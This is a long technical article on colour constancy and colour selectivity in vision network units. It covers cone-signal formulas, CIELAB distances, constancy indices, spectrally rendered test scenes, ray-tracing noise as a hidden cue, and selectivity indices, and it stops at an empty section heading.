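# Colour and Light Responses of Vision Network Units, Tested with Rendered Surfaces

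## Surface colour, light and the colour in an image

An artificial vision network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as the name of an object. Researchers have found parts of these networks that respond to some colours more than to others, and they give some of those parts labels such as "yellow". Such a label is ambiguous because the colour at any point in an image depends on both the surface there and the light falling on it. A photograph records only their combined effect. Spectral rendering, a kind of computer graphics that works with physical spectra, lets a researcher change either the surface colour or the light while keeping the other the same, and record the network's response each time.

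### From light to three numbers

Light is a mixture of wavelengths, and its colour depends on how much power it has at each one. The illuminant is the light that falls on a scene, and I(λ) is its power at wavelength λ. A surface's reflectance, R(λ), is the fraction of that light it reflects at each wavelength, between 0 and 1, and does not depend on the illuminant. The light reflected to the eye or camera has power I(λ)R(λ) at each wavelength.

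The eye reduces this whole spectrum to three numbers. The retina has three types of cone, called L, M and S because they are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each type weights the incoming light by its own sensitivity at each wavelength and adds up the result. With l(λ), m(λ) and s(λ) for the three sensitivities, the cone signals that Morimoto (2024), in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, sets out are:

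L = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) l(λ) dλ

M = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) m(λ) dλ

S = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) s(λ) dλ

A digital camera does the same with three colour filters in place of the cones, and its three sums are the red, green and blue (RGB) values of a pixel. Some rendered images given to networks hold cone signals in their three channels, and others hold RGB values.

Morimoto applies the formula to one surface, which looks purple under white light. Under an orange light, its L, M and S cone signals are 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72. Under a cool, bluish light, they are 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00. The change of light alone turns the S signal from the smallest of the three into the largest.

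The formula describes a matte surface. Glossy surfaces also have highlights, which have the same spectrum as the illuminant. The light reaching the eye from a glossy surface is a weighted sum of the matte reflection and the highlights.

### Why one pixel cannot settle the matter

Suppose, for simplicity, that light comes in only three bands and that each camera channel picks up one band. A grey surface reflects half of the light in every band. Under a yellowish light with powers of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 in the long, middle and short bands, the camera records 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25 from this surface. It records the same three numbers from a yellowish surface that reflects 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25 of the light in those bands, under a neutral light with a power of 1.0 in each.

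No calculation on that pixel alone can distinguish the grey surface from the yellowish one, and countless other combinations of light and surface would give the same pixel values. Recovering surface colour is called an ill-posed problem because the image has fewer measurements than there are unknowns.

Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025), in *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy*, deliberately rendered scenes in which a change in the light could be confused with a change in an object's surface colour. They chose illuminants and reflectances in matched steps between yellow and blue, so that one step in the illuminant changed the colour reflected from the central object exactly as much as one step in the object's reflectance. If the illuminant moved one step towards blue and the reflectance one step towards yellow, the reflected colour stayed the same. People who watched the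 object change therefore could not tell from its colour alone whether the light, the surface or both had changed, and had to use the rest of the scene. The method works only with matte objects, because a highlight would reveal the colour of the light.

Regularities in real lights and surfaces make the problem easier than the arithmetic alone suggests. Morimoto cites an analysis of 622 daylight spectra from Britain, the United States and Canada, in which mixtures of three smooth curves accurately described all the spectra. The colours of daylight lie close to a single line from yellowish through white to bluish, called the daylight locus. Green or pink light is rare without lamps. The reflectances of natural objects and paints are mostly smooth as well. When Morimoto compared 1,576 surface colours under a warm and a cool natural light, each cone type's signals under one light were almost exactly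 proportional to its signals under the other. Multiplying each cone type's signals by a single constant therefore nearly undid the change of light. In computer vision this is usually called the von Kries correction, which divides each channel by the illuminant's value in that channel. It requires an estimate of the illuminant and breaks down for hypothetical surfaces with extreme reflectances.

Even with a perfect estimate of the light, three numbers per surface cannot be enough to correct every surface exactly, because two surfaces can match under one light and differ under another (colour scientists call them metamers). Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, searched 11,302 measured reflectances for metamers of 17 paint samples and found fewer than six per sample on average, and none for eight of the samples.

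### Units, activations and layers

The networks in question are mostly convolutional. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, describe the basic operation. A filter is a small block of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each input number by the weight above it, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. It then repeats this at regular intervals across the image. The number that comes out is an activation. A filter with positive weights on the L and M channels and negative weights on the S channel, for example, has a high activation wherever the image is yellowish. (Opponent units, which one colour excites and the opposite colour inhibits, have weights of this sort.)

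A unit is one channel, which is a filter with its activations across the image, or one neuron in a layer without a spatial map. Flachot and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for one filter at one position. Units that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and their activations are the input to the next layer. In the last layers of many networks, each unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

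An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. If the receptive field covers only a patch of the grey surface in yellowish light, the input is identical to a patch of the yellowish surface in neutral light, so the activation must be identical too. The activation can differ between the two only if its receptive field includes some of the surroundings. A layer as a whole may also carry information that no single unit in it carries, because a calculation over many activations can separate cases that no single activation separates. A finding about a layer or a network's output therefore doesn't establish the same thing about a single unit.

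### Scales for colour

People describe a surface colour along three dimensions: hue (red, yellow, blue and so on), chroma (how far the colour is from grey) and lightness (how light or dark it is).

The Munsell system defines these dimensions with physical paint samples, or chips. It has 40 hues, a lightness scale (which Munsell called value) from 0 to 10, and a chroma scale from 0 to 16. For example, the chip 5GY 5/4 has a green-yellow hue, a value of 5 and a chroma of 4. The full set has 1,600 chips rather than one for every combination, because some hues can't have high chroma at some levels of lightness. The chips are useful for rendering because researchers have measured the reflectance of each one. Flachot and colleagues point out that lightness and chroma roughly correspond to properties of these measurements. A lighter chip reflects more light in total, while a chip of higher chroma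 has a less even reflectance curve, with larger differences between the wavelengths it reflects well and those it absorbs.

CIELAB is a coordinate system for the same purpose. L∗ stands for lightness, a∗ runs from greenish to reddish and b∗ from bluish to yellowish. The distance between two colours is

ΔE = √[(ΔL∗)² + (Δa∗)² + (Δb∗)²]

and the designers of the space shaped it so that equal distances look about equally large. The match with perception is only approximate, and later formulas correct some of the errors. By the common rule of thumb that Flachot and colleagues adopt, the just noticeable difference, the smallest that an average person can see between two patches side by side, is about 2.3 ΔE. The median distance between neighbouring Munsell chips is 7.3 ΔE, so neighbours are similar but plainly distinct.

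CIELAB coordinates depend on a reference white. Flachot and colleagues took theirs from the lightest chip under D65, a standard daylight spectrum, and kept it fixed. A change of light therefore shifts a surface's coordinates, and the shift can be measured in the same units as a change in surface colour. The natural lights used to train their networks had a standard deviation of 8.55 ΔE, so an ordinary change of light could alter a chip's colour in the image by more than the difference between neighbouring chips.

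### Colour constancy in people

Colour constancy means keeping the same judgement or response for a surface when the illuminant changes. People's constancy is usually partial, and the amount measured depends heavily on the experiment. Gegenfurtner and colleagues put the range of laboratory results at 15% to 80%, where 100% would be complete compensation for the light. Constancy was poor in many studies that showed flat patches on small screens, with two simulated lights side by side, and it rose as experimenters added cues. People also showed less constancy when asked to make two patches look alike than when asked to make them look like pieces of the same paper. Context can even change which colour name fits a surface. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors*, an article on computational constancy, introduces colour constancy with a picture in which a man's T-shirt looks yellow within the scene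 and green when isolated.

People can do much better when every cue is available. Gegenfurtner and colleagues asked 16 members of their department to bring in familiar coloured objects and then pick each object's colour from memory among the 1,600 Munsell chips. The tests took place in real office rooms, in plain daylight or with a coloured filter on the window. Under the filtered light, the owners picked the same chip as in plain daylight or one of its immediate neighbours in nine out of ten cases, and constancy averaged 93.9%. The remaining errors were about as large as the known imprecision of memory for these objects. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* (Morimoto, Sato and colleagues, 2025) used two projectors to stand in for sunlight and skylight, and found that constancy also generally holds well inside shadows. In at least some tasks, constancy depends on the colour of the light.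 In *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias* (Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner, 2017), people adjusted a patch until it looked grey under 40 colours of light, and their constancy was perfect on average under a bluish daylight and lower under lights further from that colour.

Evidence suggests that working out the colour of the light and subtracting it does not fully explain people's colour constancy. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) cites experiments in which people had good colour constancy but estimated the illuminant rather poorly. In the matched scenes of Virtanen and colleagues, nine observers judged the change of light and the change of paint on the same trial. Changes of light biased their judgements of the paint, but they could still identify a change of paint correctly after misjudging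 the light. Judging the light correctly clearly helped only on trials where the light had stayed the same. By the same reasoning, a network that classifies surface colours correctly under many lights need not contain any unit that tracks the light.

Logvinenko, Funt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking Colour Constancy* that colour science should abandon the concept of colour constancy, partly because measured constancy falls so far short of complete constancy. Their theoretical worry is about metamers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues tested this concern on their own data and found no significant relation between an object's susceptibility to metamers and the constancy of its owner's choices. The dispute matters less for a network than it may seem, since a score can record partial constancy without implying that complete constancy is possible.

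### The colour constancy index

That score is the colour constancy index (CCI). It is 1 when the change of light is fully discounted and 0 when it is not discounted at all. Researchers compute it in two ways, which do not always give the same value.

Flachot and colleagues start from an error. Their networks look at an object and output one Munsell chip. The error is the distance between that chip and the correct one, both under the test light, and the index compares it with the distance by which the light has moved the correct chip's colour away from its colour under D65:

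CCI = 1 − (error of the chosen chip) / (shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts the colour by 10 ΔE and the chosen chip is 2 ΔE from the correct one, the CCI is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If a network does not separate the light's tint from the surface colour, its error is about as large as the shift and its CCI is about 0. An error of 15 ΔE gives −0.5, and Flachot and colleagues interpret negative values as mistakes with some cause beyond the change of light. The index is coarse for a single image because the chips come in steps. With the same 10 ΔE shift, an error of one typical step between chips, 7.3 ΔE, lowers the CCI to 0.27.

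Heidari-Gorji and colleagues start from a match. In their virtual-reality experiment people memorised a grey lizard under neutral light and then had to find it among five lizards under a coloured light. One of the five, R, had the same reflectance as the original. Another, T, had a different reflectance, chosen so that it sent the same light to the eye as the original had done under neutral light. Someone who picks R has full constancy and someone who picks T has none. From many such choices the experimenters worked out where the person's match lies on the line between T and R, and took

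CCI = |T − Match| / |T − R|

with the distances again in CIELAB. If T and R are 10 ΔE apart and the match lies 8 ΔE from T on the way to R, the index is 0.8, or 80%. A match beyond R gives more than 100%, which means that the person has overcorrected for the light.

The two versions differ as soon as an answer misses in some direction other than back towards "no constancy". For a shift of 10 ΔE:

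| Where the answer falls | CCI from the error | CCI from the match |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct surface colour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 ΔE short of it, towards no constancy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 ΔE past it | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 ΔE to the side of the line | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| At the no-constancy point | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The sideways case assumes that one first projects the answer onto the line, as Heidari-Gorji and colleagues do with their network's outputs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated an observer with perfect constancy but random memory errors of about 5 ΔE, under lights that shifted colours by about 24 ΔE on average. The CCI averaged close to 80% when computed from the error and close to 100% when computed from the projected answer. Projection has the opposite weakness, because an answer far off to the side can still score well. A CCI of 0.8 from one formula is therefore not directly comparable with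 0.8 from the other.

### What a colour unit might follow

A unit labelled "yellow" might follow image colour, surface colour or the colour of the light. If it follows image colour, the colour of the pixels, its activation is equally high for the grey surface under yellowish light and the yellowish surface under neutral light, and it drops when a bluish light turns the yellowish surface's pixels grey. If it follows surface colour, its activation is high for the yellowish surface and low for the grey one under all of these lights. If it follows the light, its activation rises in any scene lit by yellowish light, whatever colour the surfaces are.

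## Making rendered scenes with known surfaces and lights

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs images in which the surface and the light vary independently and both are known exactly. Flachot and colleagues, working mainly at the University of Giessen in Germany, made such images with computer graphics for their 2022 study.

### From a shape to three channels

Each image in the Giessen set starts with a mesh, a model of an object's shape built from small flat polygons. The group took 2,115 meshes of natural and manufactured objects from Evermotion, a supplier of 3D models, and scaled them all to the same longest dimension. One object floats at a random position and angle in a room with three walls, a floor and a ceiling. A rectangular lamp on the ceiling lights the room. Six patches hang on the back wall, and the object never hides them. The reflectances of the room and the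 patches are the same in every image, so the patches can provide information about the light.

The object then gets the measured reflectance of one of the 1,600 Munsell chips, and the lamp gets the spectrum of one of 279 natural lights. Forty-three of the lights are standard daylights from the same series as D65, with colour temperatures from 4,000 K (yellowish) to 12,000 K (bluish), and the other 236 were measured in forests. The abstract gives the number of lights as 278, as does the abstract of the preprint, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, but the methods section gives 279, which matches the total number of images. The lights vary a good deal in colour, with 202 of them more than 10 ΔE from D65.

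A renderer, the program that computes the picture, now traces paths of light between the lamp, the surfaces and the camera. At each bounce it multiplies the light's power by the reflectance of the surface, one wavelength at a time. The object therefore also receives light that has bounced off the walls. The Giessen group used Mitsuba, a renderer that accepts measured spectra, and saved each picture with 20 channels at equally spaced wavelengths between 380 and 830 nm. They then collapsed the 20 channels to three. If C(λₖ) is the light that reaches a pixel in channel k, the L signal is, up to a constant,

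L = Σₖ C(λₖ) l(λₖ)

with the sum running over all 20 channels, and the M and S signals follow in the same way. This is the integral from the previous section, replaced by a sum. The files store the results as floating-point numbers, which avoids the rounding and clipping of ordinary image files.

The group rendered one image for every combination of chip and light, for a total of 1,600 × 279 = 446,400 images, each 128 × 128 pixels. A control set of the same size uses D65 as the light in every image. All the surfaces are matte. The group held back 212 meshes to check the networks during training, along with 28 lights in the set with changing light.

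A separate test set has 330 of the chips under four new lights, with ten images for each combination, or 13,200 images. Each light is 10 ΔE from grey. The yellow and blue lights lie on the daylight locus, and the red and green ones at right angles to it. The group also made three altered versions of the test scenes. One leaves out the six patches. Another gives the patches the colours they would have under D65, whatever light falls on the rest of the room. The last keeps the test light on the object but puts the rest of the room under D65.

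### What crossing surfaces with lights achieves

In ordinary photographs, certain surfaces tend to appear under certain lights. Grass mostly appears in daylight, and wooden furniture often appears in yellowish lamplight. If a unit responds strongly to photographs of living rooms, we cannot tell from those photographs whether it is responding to the wood or the lamps. In the Giessen set, every light falls on every chip exactly once, so the light and the chip are independent. A unit's average activation for one chip across all the lights therefore reflects the surface, and its average for one light across all the chips reflects the light.

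No existing collection of photographs is both large and labelled with the surfaces and lights in each scene. Flachot and colleagues point out that sets made for colour constancy rarely contain more than a thousand images, and that most collections with full spectra contain a few hundred at most. Hao and Funt (2019) describe a set that shows five real scenes under several lights, with only 100 images per camera. ImageNet, the collection on which many vision networks train, has millions of photographs, but they come from uncalibrated cameras. Singh, Cottaris and colleagues (2018) note in *Computational luminance constancy from naturalistic images* that even the calibrated sets do not record the reflectance and the light at each point of the scene.

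Crossing surfaces with lights does not remove every confound. Shape and position are random in the Giessen set, so two images of the same chip under different lights usually show different objects. These differences average out over thousands of images, but when measuring a single unit it is cleaner to render the same object twice and change only the light. The group did this when they tested simple methods of colour correction. They also scaled the 279 lights to the same peak, so a light with one narrow peak delivers less total power than one with a flat spectrum, and a unit that responds to brightness could appear to respond to the light's colour. For the four test lights, they equalised total power instead.

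Because the walls of the fixed room always have the same reflectance, the colour of a wall pixel is almost enough to identify the colour of the light. Singh and colleagues varied the surroundings as well. They also used Mitsuba, rendering a sphere in a library at 31 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nm. They made three image sets of increasing difficulty. Only the sphere's reflectance changed in the first, and the lights changed too in the second. In the third, the reflectances of the background objects also changed, so no single background surface reliably indicated the colour of the light. They drew the reflectances at random from a statistical model of 632 measured surfaces and the lights from a model of daylight measured in Granada.

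### Spectral, RGB and game-engine rendering

Most computer graphics doesn't use spectra, because measured spectra are scarce and using them takes more memory and computing time. An RGB renderer gives each surface three reflectances and each light three powers, and multiplies them channel by channel. The result can be wrong because each channel covers many wavelengths, and the light's power may vary across them.

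For example, a channel might cover two narrow bands, each with a weight of 0.5, and a surface might reflect 0.8 of the light in the first band and 0.2 in the second. Under a light with a power of 1 in both bands, the channel records 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Under a light with a power of 2 in the first band and none in the second, it records 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. An RGB renderer can't distinguish the two lights, because both have a channel value of 1. It multiplies that value by the surface's channel value, 0.5, and gets 0.5 in both cases.

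For a test of colour constancy this error has an awkward side effect. When the light changes in an RGB renderer, each channel of every directly lit matte surface changes by the same factor. The von Kries correction, which only nearly works for real spectra, then works perfectly. Metamers also disappear, because two surfaces with the same three reflectances match under every light. An RGB scene is therefore an easier world than the real one. In the Giessen images, by contrast, dividing by the true colour of the light still left a median error of 2.9 ΔE. (Part of that error comes from light bouncing around the room, which a single correction for the whole image cannot capture.)

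The size of the error also depends on which red, green and blue the renderer uses. Anders Langlands compared four common sets and found root-mean-square errors from 0.0058 (Rec. 2020) to 0.0130 (ACES). RGB rendering may be good enough for ordinary paint in daylight, which has a smooth spectrum, but it is riskier with fluorescent or LED lamps, whose spectra have sharp peaks.

Game engines need to draw many pictures a second, so they usually rasterise, which means projecting each surface onto the image and calculating its shade directly from the lamps, with approximations for shadows and bounced light. The pictures have the errors of RGB rendering and some additional ones. For example, a red wall may fail to tint the white object beside it, and such tints are evidence about both surface and light. *Model-driven Simulations for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that simple shading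 formulas leave out interactions across the scene altogether. Besides being fast to draw, rasterised pictures are free of the random grain that ray tracing produces.

### Preparing the images for a network trained on photographs

The Giessen group trained their networks from scratch, so the networks could take cone signals as input. A network already trained on photographs takes RGB values like those from a camera, so researchers have to convert rendered images to this form before testing its units.

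The researcher first converts the spectrum at each pixel into red, green and blue values for a particular standard, which for photographs from the web is usually sRGB. *Color*, a section of the textbook on the renderer pbrt, explains that accurate conversion for a monitor requires information about that monitor. The researcher then sets the exposure by multiplying all the images by one constant, because setting it separately for each image would hide real differences in the brightness of the lights and the paints.

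White balance needs the same treatment. A camera set to automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light and largely removes it. Doing this to each rendered image would remove most of the change of light under test. A researcher can instead balance every image for one reference light, such as D65, and leave the tints of the other lights in place. The drawback is that strongly tinted images may be unfamiliar to the network, since Flachot and colleagues describe the ImageNet photographs as "presumably white-balanced". An odd activation under a strong orange light might then be a reaction to an unusual picture, so it makes sense to begin with mild changes of light along the daylight locus.

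Some combinations of paint and light also fall outside the gamut, the range of colours that sRGB can represent. The conversion gives them values below 0 or above 1. Clipping these values to 0 or 1 can make two different chips look identical, so leaving such combinations out is safer.

Finally, sRGB images use a tone curve. For a channel value c above about 0.003, the stored value is

V = 1.055 c^(1/2.4) − 0.055

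The grey surface under yellowish light in the earlier example had red, green and blue values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25. The curve changes these to 0.74, 0.70 and 0.54. The blue value is half the red one before the curve and almost three quarters of it afterwards, so without the curve the network's input would show a darker and much yellower surface. The network's own routine steps, such as resizing the image and subtracting each channel's average value, come after the curve.

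Glossy objects complicate this last stage because their highlights can be far brighter than everything around them. Fitting this range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image file requires further compression, which distorts the relation between light and pixel value. Some researchers avoid the problem by using only matte surfaces, which makes the scenes less realistic.

### Noise that gives the light away

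Ray-traced pictures contain grain that is easy to overlook but matters a great deal for these tests. The renderer cannot follow every path of light, so it averages a random sample of paths for each pixel, and the sampling error appears as grain. The variance of this error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so taking eight times as many samples reduces its standard deviation by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8.

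The grain is also uneven. Suppose that a share p of the paths from a pixel reach the lamp, that each of those returns the same amount of light and that the rest return nothing. With N samples, the noise relative to the average brightness is

√[(1 − p) / (pN)]

With 128 samples, relative noise is about 9% at a well-lit spot where half the paths reach the lamp, and about 39% at a shadowed spot where one path in 20 does. Grain can therefore distinguish dark paint in bright light from light paint in shadow, even when their average brightness is exactly the same. The earlier argument that surface and light cannot be separated using a small patch alone depends on the two patches being identical, but in ray-traced images their noise differs.

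Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues and rendering artifacts*, tested whether networks use this clue. The networks estimated how much light a surface reflects and how much falls on it, so the results concern lightness, not hue, and the networks' outputs, not single units. The researchers rendered training and test images in three ways with the graphics program Blender: with its ray tracer, Cycles, at 128 samples per pixel; with Cycles at 1,024 samples; and with its rasterising engine, EEVEE, which leaves no grain. Networks trained on EEVEE images performed about equally well on all three kinds of test image, but those trained on Cycles images did best on Cycles images and worst on EEVEE images.

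Further tests removed parts of the scene that normally reveal the light. Removing the shadows on the floor lowered the constancy of the EEVEE-trained network by 50%. Removing shadows and shading lowered constancy by less than 10% in networks trained on Cycles images. Even with all shadows and shading gone and no natural clue to the light left, the Cycles-trained networks kept a low level of constancy.

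The full paper followed two years later: Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*. Each of its test scenes has a reference patch in the shade of a large sphere and a second patch in the light of a lamp. People adjusted the second patch until it seemed to have the same lightness as the first. For a network, the researchers found the reflectance of the second patch at which its output was the same for both. They scored the matches with the Thouless ratio, a counterpart of the CCI for lightness:

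τ = (log r_m − log r₀) / (log r₁ − log r₀)

Here r₁ is the reflectance of the reference patch, r_m is the reflectance chosen as a match, and r₀ is the reflectance at which the two patches would reflect equal amounts of light. If the reference has a reflectance of 0.4 and the second patch receives twice as much light, then r₀ is 0.2, and a match at 0.3 scores 0.58.

Three networks trained on EEVEE images averaged 0.79 in the complete scene, and their constancy fell substantially without the floor shadows. Three networks of the same design, trained and tested on Cycles images with 128 samples, had these averages:

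| Test scene | Thouless ratio of the Cycles-trained networks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 |
| Contrast between each patch and its cube made uninformative | 1.01 |
| Shadows on the floor removed | 0.95 |
| Shading and shadows on the objects removed | 0.87 |
| Both removed | 0.78 |
| Nothing left to reveal the light except noise | 0.07 |

The last row is the clearest evidence. In that condition everything except the two patches came from an image without the lamp, so the networks should have scored 0. Their score of 0.07 was small but reliably above that. Cycles differs from EEVEE in how it treats bounced light as well as in its grain, so one can't assume that the grain caused the whole rise from 0.79 to 0.97. Comparing the two Cycles sets of 2024 would separate the effects, but the abstract doesn't give separate scores for them. The grain did not help people. They averaged 0.29 on the complete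 Cycles scenes and 0.32 on the complete EEVEE scenes, and these averages fell to 0.00 and 0.04 when the clues were removed.

Mitsuba produces this kind of noise too, as the 2024 abstract mentions, so the Giessen set may be affected, but there is some reason to think the damage is limited. The room has only one lamp, and changing its spectrum multiplies every path's contribution at a given wavelength by the same factor, so the grain at that wavelength stays the same relative to the signal. A network could therefore use the noise in such a room to estimate how much of the lamp's light reaches a spot, but could learn little from it about the lamp's colour. The altered test scenes support this. When the Giessen group moved an object, with its grain, from its original room into one under D65, their networks lost their colour constancy, which they should have kept if the grain had revealed the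 object's original light. Noise would be a bigger problem in a scene with yellowish sun and bluish sky, because the grainier shadows would also be the bluer ones.

### Checks for a careful study

Flachot and colleagues suggest avoiding ray tracing in favour of rasterising, mixing images of both kinds in training, or removing the grain with denoising software. Rasterising costs some accuracy in the bounced light, so for work on colour the choice isn't obvious. They also recommend always including a condition in which good performance should be impossible. Together with the weaknesses of the image sets described above, this leads to a short list of precautions:

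- Render matched pairs of images that share the object, its position and the camera, and differ only in the light or only in the reflectance.
- Equalise the brightness of the lights, or vary it independently of their colour.
- Vary the reflectances of the surroundings, so that no wall or patch can serve as a fixed gauge of the light.
- Include scenes with no legitimate clue to the light. A network or unit that still separates surface from light there is using something it should not have.
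- Render some scenes again with new random samples, with more samples and with a rasterising engine. New random samples change only the grain, so the resulting change in a unit's activation shows how small a difference is worth interpreting.
- Use the same exposure, white balance and tone curve throughout, and report how many pixels were clipped.

### The gap between rendered and natural images

A set of images can pass all these checks and still look little like the world. The Giessen images show one floating object in one bare room, and Flachot and colleagues say that convincing outdoor scenes remain difficult. Matte surfaces also lack highlights, which can give a network a clue to the light. *Motion of glossy objects does not promote separation of lighting and surface colour* describes a test in which people had to tell a change of light from a change of surface. With fully matte objects,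 everyone performed at chance, as the experimenters intended. A simulated observer that used only the brightest pixels did much better as the surfaces became glossier.

Networks can be quite sensitive to differences between their training images and the images used to test them. In *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, Murray, Brainard and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained to estimate reflectance performed well on small variations of its training images but failed a lightness-matching task with unfamiliar images.

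The quality of the simulated light seems to matter most in the cases where it has been measured. Zhang, Jia and Ivrissimtzis (2020), in *A study of the effect of the illumination model on the generation*, made eight training sets that differed in how the renderer modelled the light, trained three kinds of network on each, and tested them on photographs of 3D-printed objects. The choice of lighting model had about as much effect as the choice of network. Recordings of real surroundings, known as light probes, worked well when they had enough resolution and resembled the place where the photographs were taken, and well-designed artificial lighting could also give good results.

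Realistic rendering can close much of the gap between rendered images and real photographs. In *CGIntrinsics*, Li and Snavely (2018) trained networks to split images into reflectance and shading, and found that the details of rendering strongly affected how well the networks handled real photographs. Networks trained only on their rendered images matched the best existing results on two collections of photographs. They also trained networks on rendered images combined with human-annotated photographs.

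These studies trained networks on rendered images and tested them on photographs. Testing the units of a photograph-trained network on rendered scenes reverses this, and success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. A unit might respond weakly to a yellow chip in a rendered room only because the room looks unlike anything in the network's training images. Comparing the unit's hue preference in photographs with its preference in rendered scenes under plain daylight, before changing the light, can help detect this problem. A more demanding test would use the method of Zhang and colleagues: paint real objects, photograph them under measured lights, render the same arrangement and compare the unit's activations for the two sets of pictures.

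## Measuring how selective a unit is for colour

A unit can follow surface colour or the colour of the light only if its activation depends on colour. Many units respond to edges, textures or shapes, and activate almost equally for a colour photograph and its black-and-white copy. Colour selectivity is how much a unit's activation depends on colour rather than on the pattern of light and dark alone. Researchers measure it mainly by removing the colour from the images that activate a unit most, by finding the direction in a colour space to which it is most sensitive, or by recolouring parts of its preferred image. These methods use photographs and flat shapes, not rendered scenes. Most results are for single units in convolutional networks that classify objects in photographs.

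### Removing the colour from preferred images

Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, proposed an early index of colour selectivity and found that selectivity fell from the early layers of a network to the deeper ones. The version that later studies use starts with a search. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs, usually ImageNet, through the network and keeps the 100 patches that give the unit its highest activations. The researcher then converts the patches to greyscale and records the activations again. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, write out the resulting colour selectivity index (CSI), which amounts to

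CSI = 1 − (Σⱼ gⱼ) / (Σⱼ cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the activation for patch j in colour and gⱼ the activation for the same patch in grey. If the activations add up to 800 in colour and 200 in grey, the index is 0.75. If removing the colour makes no difference, it is 0. Zini and colleagues grade units with cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.25. A cut-off above 0 makes sense because the researcher chose the patches for their high activations in colour, so almost any alteration to them will tend to lower the activation a little.

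A unit with a high index can still respond to more than one colour. Suppose a unit's activation equals the red value of a pixel. A pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) gives an activation of 1. A standard greyscale conversion turns that pixel into roughly (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which lowers the activation to 0.3. The index is therefore 0.7, although a white pixel (1, 1, 1) activates the unit just as strongly as the red one.

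The result of a single comparison between colour and grey may also depend on the colour's luminance and saturation. *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* describes a stricter test for "red" units, which uses a uniform disc or square at three levels of luminance and four levels of saturation. A unit passes only if its activation is higher for red than for grey at every luminance and every saturation above zero.

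The CSI gives the size of a unit's dependence on colour but not the hue. To find the hue, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, average the preferred patches into one picture, which they call the neuron feature. Each patch Iⱼ has a weight wⱼ, its activation divided by the unit's highest activation for any image:

NF = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ

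with N at most 100. If the preferred patches have many different colours, the average comes out greyish. Rafegas and colleagues then compute a second kind of index from this picture alone:

α = (1/90°) arccos[(b · v) / (|b| |v|)]

Here v is the main direction along which the colours of the picture's pixels vary, and b is the axis from dark to light. If the pixels vary only in brightness, the angle between them is 0° and the index is 0. If the pixels vary mainly in colour, the angle approaches 90° and the index approaches 1. In VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, Rafegas and colleagues counted 40% of the units in the first layer as colour selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers.

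This version's weak point is that it measures the images and not the unit's response to a change of colour. A unit that responds to the shape and texture of lemons would have a yellow neuron feature because lemons are yellow, even if a grey lemon activated it equally well. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* mentions the same limitation, which is that the method assumes a unit's colour properties are those of its average preferred patch.

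### A preferred direction in colour space

The first layer allows a more direct measurement, because its filters (often called kernels) apply their weights straight to the pixels. In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner examined AlexNet, an object-recognition network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Flachot describes their method in his doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They trained 34 copies of AlexNet on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet and added the existing trained version. Random steps in the training made each copy slightly different. Each of the 35 copies had 96 kernels in its first layer, so they had 3,360 kernels to measure.

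They placed each kernel's preferred direction in a colour space built from the training photographs. The axes are the principal components of the pixel colours, which means the direction along which the colours vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and then the one left over. One axis runs from dark to light and the other two are chromatic. If a kernel's preferred direction has chromatic components d₁ and d₂ and a light–dark component d₃, two angles describe it:

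hue angle = atan2(d₂, d₁)

elevation = arctan(|d₃| / √(d₁² + d₂²))

A kernel at an elevation of 0° responds only to colour, at 90° only to light and dark, and at 45° equally to both. Flachot and Gegenfurtner therefore classed kernels below 45° as colour kernels and those above it as luminance kernels. For example, a kernel with components 0.8, 0 and 0.6 has an elevation of 37° and counts as a colour kernel. The unit with only a red input would also be a colour kernel, at about 35°, if the light–dark axis weights the three channels equally.

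About half the kernels fell on each side of the 45° border, in two fairly distinct clusters. The colour kernels tended to lie along the two chromatic axes, but the tendency was broad and appeared only in the pooled data from all 35 networks. The rule treats equal steps along each axis as equal changes, but photographs generally vary more in brightness than along the chromatic axes. A kernel just below 45° may therefore still respond mostly to brightness in a photograph.

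AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two parallel streams, one for each of the two graphics processors used to train it, and noticed that one stream came to process mostly colour and the other mostly light and dark. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that this separation was significantly above chance in 32 of their 35 networks and nearly perfect in many. Networks with more separation were slightly more accurate (r = 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all 35, so the separation wasn't necessary for good performance.

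### Coloured discs in the deeper layers

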